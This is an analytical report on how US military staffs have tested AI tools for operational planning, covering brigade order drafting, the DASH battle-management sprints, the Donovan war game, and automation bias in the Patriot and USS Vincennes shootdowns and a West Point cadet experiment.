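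The battalions gained time as well. At Fort Polk, Bell says, a brigade normally publishes its defence order about when Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance. His order was ready 72 hours ahead. The battalions built every planned obstacle, rehearsed, and then built more obstacles. Their defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

### Errors and missing comparisons

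The tools made mistakes that could have killed soldiers in a real operation. The captains list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume a polished draft had been checked. The captains do not say how many errors the chiefs found or how long it took to find them. Their list also cannot include errors that the chiefs missed.

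All of this evidence comes from people who took part in the experiment. No comparison brigade fought the same battle without AI, and neither account cites an independent grade for the orders, although the training centre has its own observers. The captains write that the tool made fewer errors than officers do when they extract tasks by hand, but they give no counts. The successful defence is also weak evidence that the tools helped, because the brigade had prepared for a year and brought more than 500 drones, and Geronimo never located its command posts. A stronger test would give two similar staffs the same mission, let only one use AI, and have graders mark the orders without knowing which staff wrote them.

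The setting also made the software easier to use. The captains describe the setting as connected and unclassified, and warn that commercial cloud models may be unavailable when an enemy attacks the network. Bell's main command post, which did most of the planning, spent the first four days at an airfield before moving into the exercise area.

### AI as the higher headquarters

The Army's Command and General Staff College gave language models more latitude in a two-week exercise. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), by the tactics instructor Thad Weist, describes how 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division while AI played the corps above them. The college had too few people to play the corps. Its control cell was one Medical Service officer with limited experience of targeting and intelligence collection.

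The faculty built the system on Vantage, an Army data platform. It used two ontologies, which are sets of linked records like those behind Maven. One held the division's material, from the receipt of its mission to its orders and staff estimates. The other held intelligence and operations summaries from previous years, which gave the model context for its own summaries. The faculty also converted doctrine manuals, including some on Chinese tactics, into structured records that the model could draw on.

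The model then wrote the messages a corps would send down, such as daily updates on the neighbouring divisions, reports of damage to enemy forces and warnings about rocket systems near a river crossing. When the faculty put one neighbouring division 12 hours behind, the model wrote two new intelligence requirements about a possible gap between the units.

The faculty fed the generated summaries back into the system, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. Weist calls this "iterative learning", but more likely the model just had more text to work from, some of which it had written itself. This does little harm in an exercise, where the controllers define the enemy, but in a real headquarters the model could invent a rocket battery in one summary and treat it as fact in a later one.

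The products also became much longer. Summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years now averaged 20, and they included an updated commander's intent, which Bell's brigade never let AI write. Weist sees a benefit in an officer being able to produce such guidance without the relevant expertise, but the medical officer was poorly placed to find a mistake about artillery in a document that long. Weist also warns that staffs may accept AI output uncritically and end up with "voluminous but shallow" products.

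Students at the Marine Corps' staff college showed a similar pattern. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found, from surveys and usage data, that they turned to a language model mostly during mission analysis and when they worked outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. This is a natural way to learn an unfamiliar job, but it means people rely on the tool most where they are least able to check it. Bell's section chiefs, by contrast, were reviewing material in their own fields.

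### Denzel's objection

A draft can also mislead even when every fact in it is right. Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, used language models there, including Anthropic's Claude through Maven, to help design a campaign. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026), he argues that "the willingness to say no" has replaced time as the scarcest resource in a headquarters.

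Denzel argues that a campaign plan has to settle which objective comes first when there are not enough forces for all of them. More data cannot settle this, because someone with authority has to choose. Language models tend to produce evenly weighted objectives and balanced lines of effort, which look complete. Suppose a force has enough engineers to keep open only one of two bridges. A fluent draft can give each bridge its own task and purpose, and a reader may not notice that nobody has decided which bridge to give up. Slow drafting used to make planners dwell on such conflicts. Now a staff can have a plan ready to brief before it has faced them, and Denzel says he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

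Denzel does not want staffs to stop using the models. His team had the models write several descriptions of the purpose of U.S. Forces Japan, which combines military readiness with alliance management, policy and diplomacy. Each description was orderly but distorted some part of the command's work, usually by ranking one role below another. The planners studied where the descriptions failed and concluded that no single description was adequate. They recommended that the commander accept three distinct roles, each with its own missions. Denzel thinks staffs should routinely show commanders competing drafts with an analysis of where each fails.

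Lajeunesse and colleagues do not mention Denzel, but their article contains an answer to him. They say that the hours saved on clerical work became "cognitive time", which the commander and staff used to understand the problem, visualize the fight and weigh risk. The staff's workflow supports this, because officers built the concept at the map before a model drafted the order, so they could make the hard choices first. The answer is weaker for mission analysis, where officers started from the tool's list of tasks. It also assumes that the staff will keep the time it saves, but a division that learns its brigades can write an order in 12 hours may start giving them only that long.

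Some of the disagreement comes from the different levels of command. Bell's brigade received its mission from a division, while Denzel's headquarters had to work out what its mission was. A balanced but undecided draft is probably more dangerous in Japan than at Fort Polk, although a brigade commander also has to choose a main effort.

### Reviewing instead of drafting

When AI makes drafting easier, work moves from the people who write to the people who check. In the captains' example, the first draft was ready by about the thirteenth hour, but a finished order took roughly 23 hours. If that cycle was typical, about ten hours separated the two, and the staff must have spent part of that time correcting and refining the text.

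Checking an AI draft, like checking a classifier's detections, can use up much of the time the software saved. A person's rough draft often has a gap or a question mark where the writer was unsure, which shows the reviewer where to look, but a language model's draft may have no such marks. Reviewers can also become a bottleneck. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) warns that uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. If a plans cell drafts three orders while its only engineer has time to check one, the staff must either wait or issue two orders that no engineer has read.

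The captains recommend a named validator for each type of product, a single authoritative version, and a system for tracking changes. They believe a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that does not adopt it.

Much of the drafting that AI replaces used to train junior officers. A lieutenant who writes a movement plan has to find out how long the column is, measure the road and notice that the engineers need the same bridge at the same hour. Reading a finished plan teaches less of this, especially to someone who has never written one. The section chiefs at Fort Polk had presumably learned to plan before they had AI tools, which would have helped them spot a wrong travel time. Their successors may lack that experience. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes Army doctrine, advises colleagues to treat AI as "a resourceful and motivated young officer", according to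 DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*. But a real young officer also learns to review drafts by having their own corrected.

The evidence that people lose skills this way comes mostly from outside military staffs. Just Security cites a study suggesting that continuous exposure to AI might "deskill" doctors who perform endoscopies. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which users relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The article also found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors such effects among its own users. The Army Research Laboratory still lists the skills planners will need alongside AI as a subject for future work.

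AI could also give junior officers more practice. Pitts blames poor planning at training centres partly on a lack of repetition at home. Weist suggests a battalion could war-game in its own barracks with a model playing the higher headquarters, without waiting for a real one to be free. Its lieutenants would learn more if they wrote the battalion's orders themselves.

Bell similarly had his infantry squads, platoons and companies run their first live-fire exercises without digital systems and add the technology later. The captains want staffs to rehearse planning without AI in case the network fails, and those rehearsals would also give junior officers a chance to write orders.

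## Two tests of machine-made plans: Nellis and US Army North

Bell's brigade left the choice of a course of action to people working at a map. Elsewhere the American military has let software propose the plans, and two tests in 2025 had very different results. In an Air Force experiment in Las Vegas, the best of several AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and the Air Force judged 97 percent of them workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed. At a US Army War College war game a few months earlier, officers found that a language-model tool generated movement times instead of calculating them.

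### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force experiment belongs to a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, named after Nellis Air Force Base, hosts the sprints in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Over two weeks, software developers work beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and build tools for one part of the battle managers' job. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that American and Canadian crews took part in the first sprint in April 2025. The Air Force claimed afterwards that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*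 (2025).

DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the series, told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for cloudy weather. A reviewer can easily miss such a mistake, because the aircraft, weapon and target all look right and only the weather rules out the combination.

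The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable and rated the software about as accurate as people. It also said that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. A single omission therefore probably caused most of the errors in that case. Software that generates many options will repeat such an omission across them. If a program ignores cloud cover, for example, every infrared option on a cloudy day may be wrong. The options also take a long time to check. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review one vendor's options for a single problem.

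DASH 3 began in September 2025 with a broader task. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to produce courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Even the airstrike has many solutions, because a bomber can approach from several directions and each calls for different refuelling, surveillance and attacks on air defences.

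The Air Force published the results in January 2026. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying that the tools took less than a minute to generate plans that considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. He called them "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. (Going from 19 minutes to one would save about 95 percent of the time, so the speed figures may come from different tools or problems.)

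The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, compared with 48 percent for typical human performance. Henley does not report the other tools' scores, the number of plans behind the percentages, or any score for people working with the tools, which is how a headquarters would use them.

The people were at a disadvantage too. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organizers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and given them only an hour to solve their problems. Most knew the Air Force's air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare equipment. The organizers also gave participants unclassified approximations of the classified networks and performance data that crews normally use. A staff that had studied one region for months would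 probably have scored above 48 percent. But wars also present staffs with unfamiliar problems at short notice, so the handicap was partly realistic.

### What "viable" meant

Henley reports that the plans were "viable and tactically valid" but does not define the phrase. War on the Rocks, which cites the test in an argument for smaller headquarters, explains the phrase as meaning that a plan could work within operational constraints such as fuel and force composition. These constraints match the factors Ohlund listed, so this definition is probably close to the evaluators' standard. Henley does not say who the evaluators were or whether they knew which plans came from software.

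Suppose a plan sends a bomber and two escorts to a target 900 kilometres away. An evaluator can check whether the aircraft have the range, whether a tanker can meet them, whether the weapons suit the target and whether everyone arrives on time. Three routes might pass all these checks, and one might put the force's only tanker within reach of enemy missiles. The commander would still have to decide whether the target was worth that risk.

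The percentages also count options, but a commander needs one good plan for each problem, so a score of 48 percent does not mean that people failed on half the problems. If a human team offered three options, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one would be valid for about 86 percent of problems. In practice the chances are not independent, since a team that misreads a fuel table will probably get all three options wrong. Someone must also recognize which option is valid.

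Weather played a limited part in the test because the simulation could not fully represent it. People introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described, in which cloud blocks a weapon's sensor.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said that some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is consistent with the 97 percent figure, because a feasible plan can still lack much of what a crew needs to carry it out. In the decision-making model Ohlund's team uses, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

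The Air Force has since begun joining the steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that in May 2026 it combined software from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Ohlund saw the experiment as proof that diverse tools can work together to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Combining the tools also creates a new way for errors to spread. If the program that chooses weapons overlooks the clouds, the next program may build a complete and consistent plan around a weapon that cannot detect its target.

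### The preparation before the clock started

People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, with their probabilities of defeating particular targets. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, whereas the people, under pressure, forgot or misremembered parts of the package.

But the company with the 97 percent score had to prepare the package before the computer could read it. Ohlund explained that the company had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives. Normalizing data means putting it into a common form. One table might give a missile's range in nautical miles and another in kilometres, or two tables might use different names for the same aircraft. A planner can usually sort this out, but a program may compare the numbers without converting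 them or count one aircraft as two.

Translating a narrative takes more judgment. Suppose the commander wants to protect the drifting ship without widening the conflict. Somebody has to turn that guidance into a rule before a planning program can use it, such as keeping all aircraft at least 50 kilometres from the enemy's coast. A limit of 20 kilometres would allow more plans and carry more risk. As with a classifier's threshold, an engineer who picks the number makes part of the commander's decision about risk. Ohlund did not describe the translations the company made, but any program that works from explicit constraints needs somebody to write them.

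The comparison of one minute with 19 includes none of this work, and Ohlund did not say how long it took. If one engineer had spent 30 hours on it, and the tool then saved 18 minutes on each problem, it would have taken 100 problems to recover the time. A headquarters could reach that number quickly with missile tables, which change slowly and serve for many plans. It would be harder with the commander's intent and the enemy's positions, because these change with each new operation and somebody has to translate them again, perhaps during the hours the software was meant to save. As with the XVIII Airborne Corps' 20-person cell, some of the labour moved to people who are not counted in the headline figure.

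Instructors did similar work for a staff-college war game described in Small Wars Journal (2026). They wrote and tested a set of prompts beforehand, along with templates that made the language model answer in a fixed structure. Students then had two hours of training, which included telling the model to use the supplied missile tables to calculate the probability of a kill.

### Donovan and US Army North

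US Army North, the Army's headquarters for operations in North America, is a theater army, which means it plans for a whole region. In late May 2025, the Army War College tested Scale AI's generative AI system, Donovan, in a weeklong war game on planning at US Army North's level. William Barry and Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox of the War College reported on the game that August in *Centaur in Training*, part of the college's *Issue Papers*. The college describes the game as the first classified war game to focus on war plans at the theater-army level.

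Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, explain that when someone asked Donovan for a movement time, the system guessed from its database instead of calculating it. Its movement tables were even less reliable because it lacked geospatial reasoning, the ability to work out distances, routes and positions on the ground. It also could not recall earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory.

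The memory problem arises because a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If planners learn on Monday that a port has closed, and that message has left the window by Thursday, the model's plan may still send ships there. Software can store the message and return it to the window later, but somebody has to design that process and decide which facts to keep. In Las Vegas the people were the ones who forgot things, but the whole briefing there was about 20 pages, and a theater army produces far more in a week of planning.

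Wilcox and Pfaff give no error rates and do not compare Donovan with a staff working without it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, repeats the three findings and shares an author, so the two articles are one source of evidence. Wilcox and Barry had taken a position before the game. Earlier in May, they argued in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* that the Army could not fully trust probabilistic models with precise calculations and should combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. Their example was calculating the time and fuel an infantry brigade would need to get from an airfield through difficult terrain to its battle positions, which they wrote would take a talented planner several hours and a combined system a few seconds.

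### Why the model guesses a march time

If a brigade with 400 vehicles travels 150 kilometres by road at an average of 25 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle arrives after six hours. With 100 metres between vehicles, the column is about 40 kilometres long, so the last one arrives roughly an hour and 36 minutes later. The whole move takes about seven hours and 36 minutes, before any halts.

A language model working alone may skip these steps and answer "six hours" because similar documents contain similar sentences. That answer would leave out the tail of the column. The model also needs the length of the road. Its training text may contain the distance between two large cities, but probably not between an airfield gate and a particular hill, so it may substitute the straight-line distance or a typical one.

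Developers can fix much of this by connecting the model to other software. The model writes a request with the start, destination and vehicle type. A route planner then measures the road, a calculator works out the time, and the model copies the result into the plan. Many current language models can use tools this way. The remaining mistakes tend to be in the request, as when the model enters the speed of trucks for a column that includes tracked vehicles. The model may also answer without consulting the tool, which is presumably why the staff-college students had to learn to tell it to use the missile tables.

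The Las Vegas results support the view that Donovan's problems with arithmetic and routes can be fixed. The Air Force did not identify the companies or publish their designs, but according to Ohlund, the tools handled fuel, timing and routes. The War College tested one product, Donovan, as it stood in 2025. In a related game that July, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has evolved since.

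Donovan did not improve after the May game, according to Wilcox and Pfaff. The programme that paid for the licences had no way to fund further development, so the officers who found the faults could not get them fixed.

There is little direct evidence about newer models with mapping tools. Bell's doubts about language models and terrain rest on one brigade's experience with the tools it had. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* is more optimistic, arguing that AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, are mature enough for wide but bounded use in war games and planning. Scale AI sells such systems, and the paper concedes that experiments so far have yielded "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. A useful comparison would give one model the same movement problems with and without a route planner, and check both sets of answers against a transport officer's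 calculations.

### Short problems and open-ended plans

The two tests differed in almost every respect, so nobody can attribute the gap in their results to a single cause.

| | DASH 3 | US Army North war game |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short battle-management problems | War planning for a theater army over a week |
| Material | About 20 unclassified pages, which the leading company reformatted | Secret-level planning material |
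| Software | Tools prepared for the task | Donovan, a general language-model product |
| Evidence | Share of plans that evaluators judged viable | Observations by the war gamers |

The type of problem probably explains much of it. Software can search for a plan when somebody has already listed the options and the limits. Four kinds of aircraft, five weapons and six routes make 120 combinations, and a program can test each one against the fuel, range and timing limits and discard those that fail. People would have time to look at only a few.

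A theater army has no such list when it begins to plan. Its staff has to read documents that may conflict, decide what higher headquarters wants and work out which limits matter. If nobody enters the fact that the force has only one usable port, the software cannot reject a plan that needs two.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a case of this kind from July 18, 2025, during a War College course for theater-army staff officers. A team in a game about the Pacific asked Donovan for an initial plan. The plan did not account for resource limits, but it looked valid, and the team built on it. About 30 minutes into play, the officers realized that it would not work. One still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The evaluators in Las Vegas were looking for this type of fault, whereas the players in the Pacific game had to find it themselves after they had begun to rely on the plan.

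Open planning also requires a staff to notice what the documents omit. In another War College exercise that month, students prepared American policy options after a Chinese cyberattack. They left out Taiwan, and Donovan never raised it. The exercise shows that a model can fail to catch a staff's omission when the staff's own material sets the limits of the discussion. Wilcox and Metcalf go further than this example supports when they conclude that generative models cannot reason about situations without precedent because they draw on patterns in existing data. Taiwan is a familiar subject in discussions of China, and the students missed it too. Donovan might well have named it if they had asked which regional issues they had overlooked.

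### A viable plan and an adapting enemy

An enemy can defeat a plan that meets every stated constraint. Suppose a planning program always picks the shortest route that avoids known missile batteries. After a few raids, the enemy can predict the next route and hide a battery beside it. The new plan still passes the checks on fuel, timing and weapons, but the aircraft fly into an ambush. A longer route would have been better, but its viability score would have been no higher.

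War on the Rocks points out that an adversary could also feed a headquarters decoy formations and false signals without touching its software. Missile battery locations in a sprint's prepared data are correct by definition, but in a war some batteries will be decoys and others will be missing from the picture, and a program can produce a viable plan for attacking the decoys. People fall for decoys too, so a fair test would give human planners and software the same misleading reports and compare how often each group asked for another look.

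Testing plans against an enemy who responds would require an opposing team that watches the first moves, changes its own plan and tries to win. Because a good plan can fail and a poor one can succeed, as Pfaff notes, the organizers would need to repeat the game many times with plans from people, from software and from the two together. The results would also depend on the opposing team's skill, so no single score would hold for every enemy.

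Using a language model as the opponent would make it much easier to repeat a wargame. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes how students at the college tried part of this in November 2025, when an AI system generated the enemy's reactions and the students met to validate them. Such a review matters most when the same model also drafted the friendly plan. If the model's plan assumes that an enemy brigade will defend a river line, the model is likely to make the enemy defend that line in the game, and the plan will appear to work.

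## Air-defence crews and experiments on checking a machine's advice

The officer in the Pacific war game who defended Donovan's plan because the machine had approved it showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. Air-defence crews were working with automated systems decades before staffs had language models, and official inquiries into two of their accidents recorded what the crews saw and how long they had. A crew in Kuwait believed a false label on a screen in 2003, and a crew in the Persian Gulf misread correct data in 1988.

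### The Patriot battery in Kuwait

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors to them. Its operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, notes that the Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

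Shortly before three in the morning on March 23, local time, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. This account comes from the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, published in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

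The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using rules broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The British inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The missing reply was not independent evidence for the computer's label, though it seemed to confirm it, because it had already helped to produce that label. To test the label, the crew needed evidence from another source, such as a headquarters that knew the Tornado was on its way home.

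The battery had little access to such evidence. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as friendly.

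Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training covered generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms. The inquiry called the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained, and both could be true. The crew followed its rules of engagement, which the inquiry listed among the contributory factors.

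CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion. The two incidents killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. This design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

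With so few real missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software can be wrong in a large share of its alerts. If it had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms and nine correct alerts, and a crew that believed every alert would have been wrong almost half the time. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

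### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's combat system, Aegis, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control, recorded the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. But 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that the airliner was descending.

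The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs how this happened. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when one of its guns jammed. To keep the other gun on target, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the operations room. Only about seven minutes passed between when the airliner was first detected and the order to fire.

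Early in those seven minutes, the sailor responsible for identification picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and he announced an F-14. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The sailor had aimed his IFF query at the airfield, and the equipment did not follow the airliner unless he adjusted it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

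The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose display would have shown the altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who joined the investigation thought this might be "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the report without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The captain, Will Rogers, relied on his adviser and was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

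Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have determined whether Rogers fired, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. One of Rogers's earlier decisions gives Crist's view some support. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers's adviser asked to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had not detected the electronic signals he expected from a fighter. He was still weighing evidence, so a correct altitude might have made him wait again.

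*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation and states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe contradicts this, writing that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The crew therefore had no correct identification from Aegis to overrule. They believed a colleague's report about a number that several of them could have read themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

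Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents partly to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. The missing altitude display fits his argument. Crowe recommended that designers consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted a senior watch officer to confirm any important report that changed the picture just as the captain neared the decision to fire. That rule would take a crew a few seconds to follow, and a staff could easily adopt it.

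### Army and Navy supervision

Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same levels of automation. In either system, people can identify every track themselves or let the software do it. The software can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army used these options in Patriot with how the US Navy used them in Aegis.

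| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies a track | The 2002 Army manual makes automatic engagement the default | Several qualified officers and sailors take part, and can do the task by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| What training stressed | Critics described "rote drills" with little practice in judgment | A 1991 manual warns that IFF may malfunction and tells crews to get more units to examine the contact |
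| Where responsibility lay in practice | Operators tended to leave it to the machine | The Navy placed it on the people on watch |

The same Navy manual instructs crews to assume that a contact is an enemy when time is short and no correct IFF response arrives. A crew following that instruction would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF much as the Patriot software treated the Tornado. The manual appeared three years after the 1988 Vincennes accident. Its warnings may reflect lessons from the accident, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned beforehand.

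Requiring a human decision did not guarantee that anyone checked the machine's advice. In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, so the record would show that a person had approved the shot. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that, with badly trained staff, such a system is in effect "a fully automated system".

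A handful of accidents cannot show which service's arrangement is safer. The systems had different jobs, and a ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. They recommend that organizations set standards for what users must understand about a system and review their policies whenever its capabilities change.

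### An experiment with West Point cadets

Inquiries examine the rare decisions that ended badly, while experiments can also count how often people resist a wrong answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets were not yet officers, and they leave the study of mid- and late-career officers to future research.

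Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, then judged ten test pictures with limits of seven or ten seconds. Participants answered first. In most trials, an adviser then offered an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right.

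They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education, drawn from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. That experiment covered 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues say that automation bias in that experiment varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident.

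| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed the answer when the adviser was described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed the answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

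In the easier trials, where a careful look at the picture gave the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The percentages in the second row are lower because their denominator includes trials where the AI was right. The third row is the better guide to what happens when a machine errs, though it also includes people who had already made the same mistake and so had nothing to change.

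Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar.

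The paper's second main finding is less secure. The paper reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. But the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so this figure would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice. The count apparently includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it. The study therefore does not show that distrust of machines is a bigger problem than excessive trust.

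### Stated confidence, timing and explanations

The description of the adviser's testing had a clear effect on the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public responded to neither. (The paper also tabulates higher overall switching rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 for the public, so the contrast between conditions is safer to rely on than the exact levels.)

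Kahn and colleagues count this response as good judgment, because the cadets gave more weight to a system with a better record. In the experiment, however, the system's description was unrelated to whether its advice was right. The officers most willing to listen to evidence about testing may also be the easiest to mislead with a poor summary of it. A label such as "extensively tested" would not have helped the crew in Kuwait unless the tests had included friendly aircraft descending with a broken IFF.

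People who answer before seeing the advice can compare it with their own judgment, and their first answers leave a record of any disagreement. This is a sensible precaution, but the cadet experiment cannot show how much it helps, because everyone answered first. Measuring this would require a second group that saw the advice at the start. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the time limit from that of the more heavily obscured pictures.

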